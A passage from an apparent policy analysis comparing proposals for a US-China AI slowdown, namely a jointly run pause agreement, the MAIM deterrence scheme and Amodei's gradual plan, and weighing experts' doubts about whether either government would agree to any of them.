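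On paper, the agreement Scher and colleagues propose treats the United States and China alike. Both would obey the same limits, sit on the council that runs it, and use their own intelligence services to verify compliance. But the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so they consider the lead short-lived anyway. Trump thinks the lead is at least twice as long and plainly values it more. Smaller countries would have less say than either power, since the council would begin with these two, though it could admit others.

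MAIM instead starts with threats and moves to verification later. In principle it also treats both sides alike, because any state may disable any other's bid for dominance. But the two sides are equal only while each can attack the other's datacenters. If one learns to protect its datacenters and the other does not, the first can cross the line with little fear of attack.

MAIM also needs some of its verification from the start. A state that threatens to attack only after a breach has to know whether one has happened, or it may attack a compliant project and weaken everyone's reason to comply. Threats could lead reluctant governments to negotiate, but they could also lead a government to hide its research, which would make the later regime harder to establish.

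Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a more gradual plan in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies, the companies coordinate the speed of their progress, and governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is a strength of the plan because a leading AI company would be the first to accept a limit on itself.

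Between countries, however, the plan treats the United States and China unequally, because Amodei also wants chip controls to preserve the American lead. He has a serious reason, since a country that is far enough ahead can take time for safety work without being overtaken. But China would have to slow down while behind, and the United States would keep the controls that could hold it there. Roussel and colleagues found in their model that the trailing state must fear catastrophe much more than the leader before it will pause. Amodei's plan would therefore probably work better as a rule among American companies than as a line that Beijing recognized for itself. Washington could make the plan more attractive to Beijing by promising to ease some chip controls as China let inspectors confirm that people were overseeing its research, although Amodei has not proposed this.

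### Doubts about an agreement

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist yet. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If so, Trump might become less willing as China catches up, though a closer race would also make an accident on either side more likely.

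Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He points out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so each has something to lose by stopping. McGuire still sees value in a dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks, which Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls "the low-hanging fruit".

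Trump's own objection, to any "globalist regulation", is broader and rules out anything like the MIRI agreement while he is president. It less clearly rules out two matching declarations, which each country would enforce under its own laws, and his talk of "moderate regulations" suggests some room for them. Chan's forecast also concerns a treaty, the most demanding of the four forms. But a declaration that slowed American laboratories would still need the approval of a president who said on November 20 that "whoever wins SI wins".

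Even a working channel can close over an unrelated dispute. The United States and China have held talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. China halted them in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Ships and aircraft changed little in those twenty months, but AI research is changing so fast that an interruption of the same length could leave two governments trying to enforce a line their laboratories had long since crossed.
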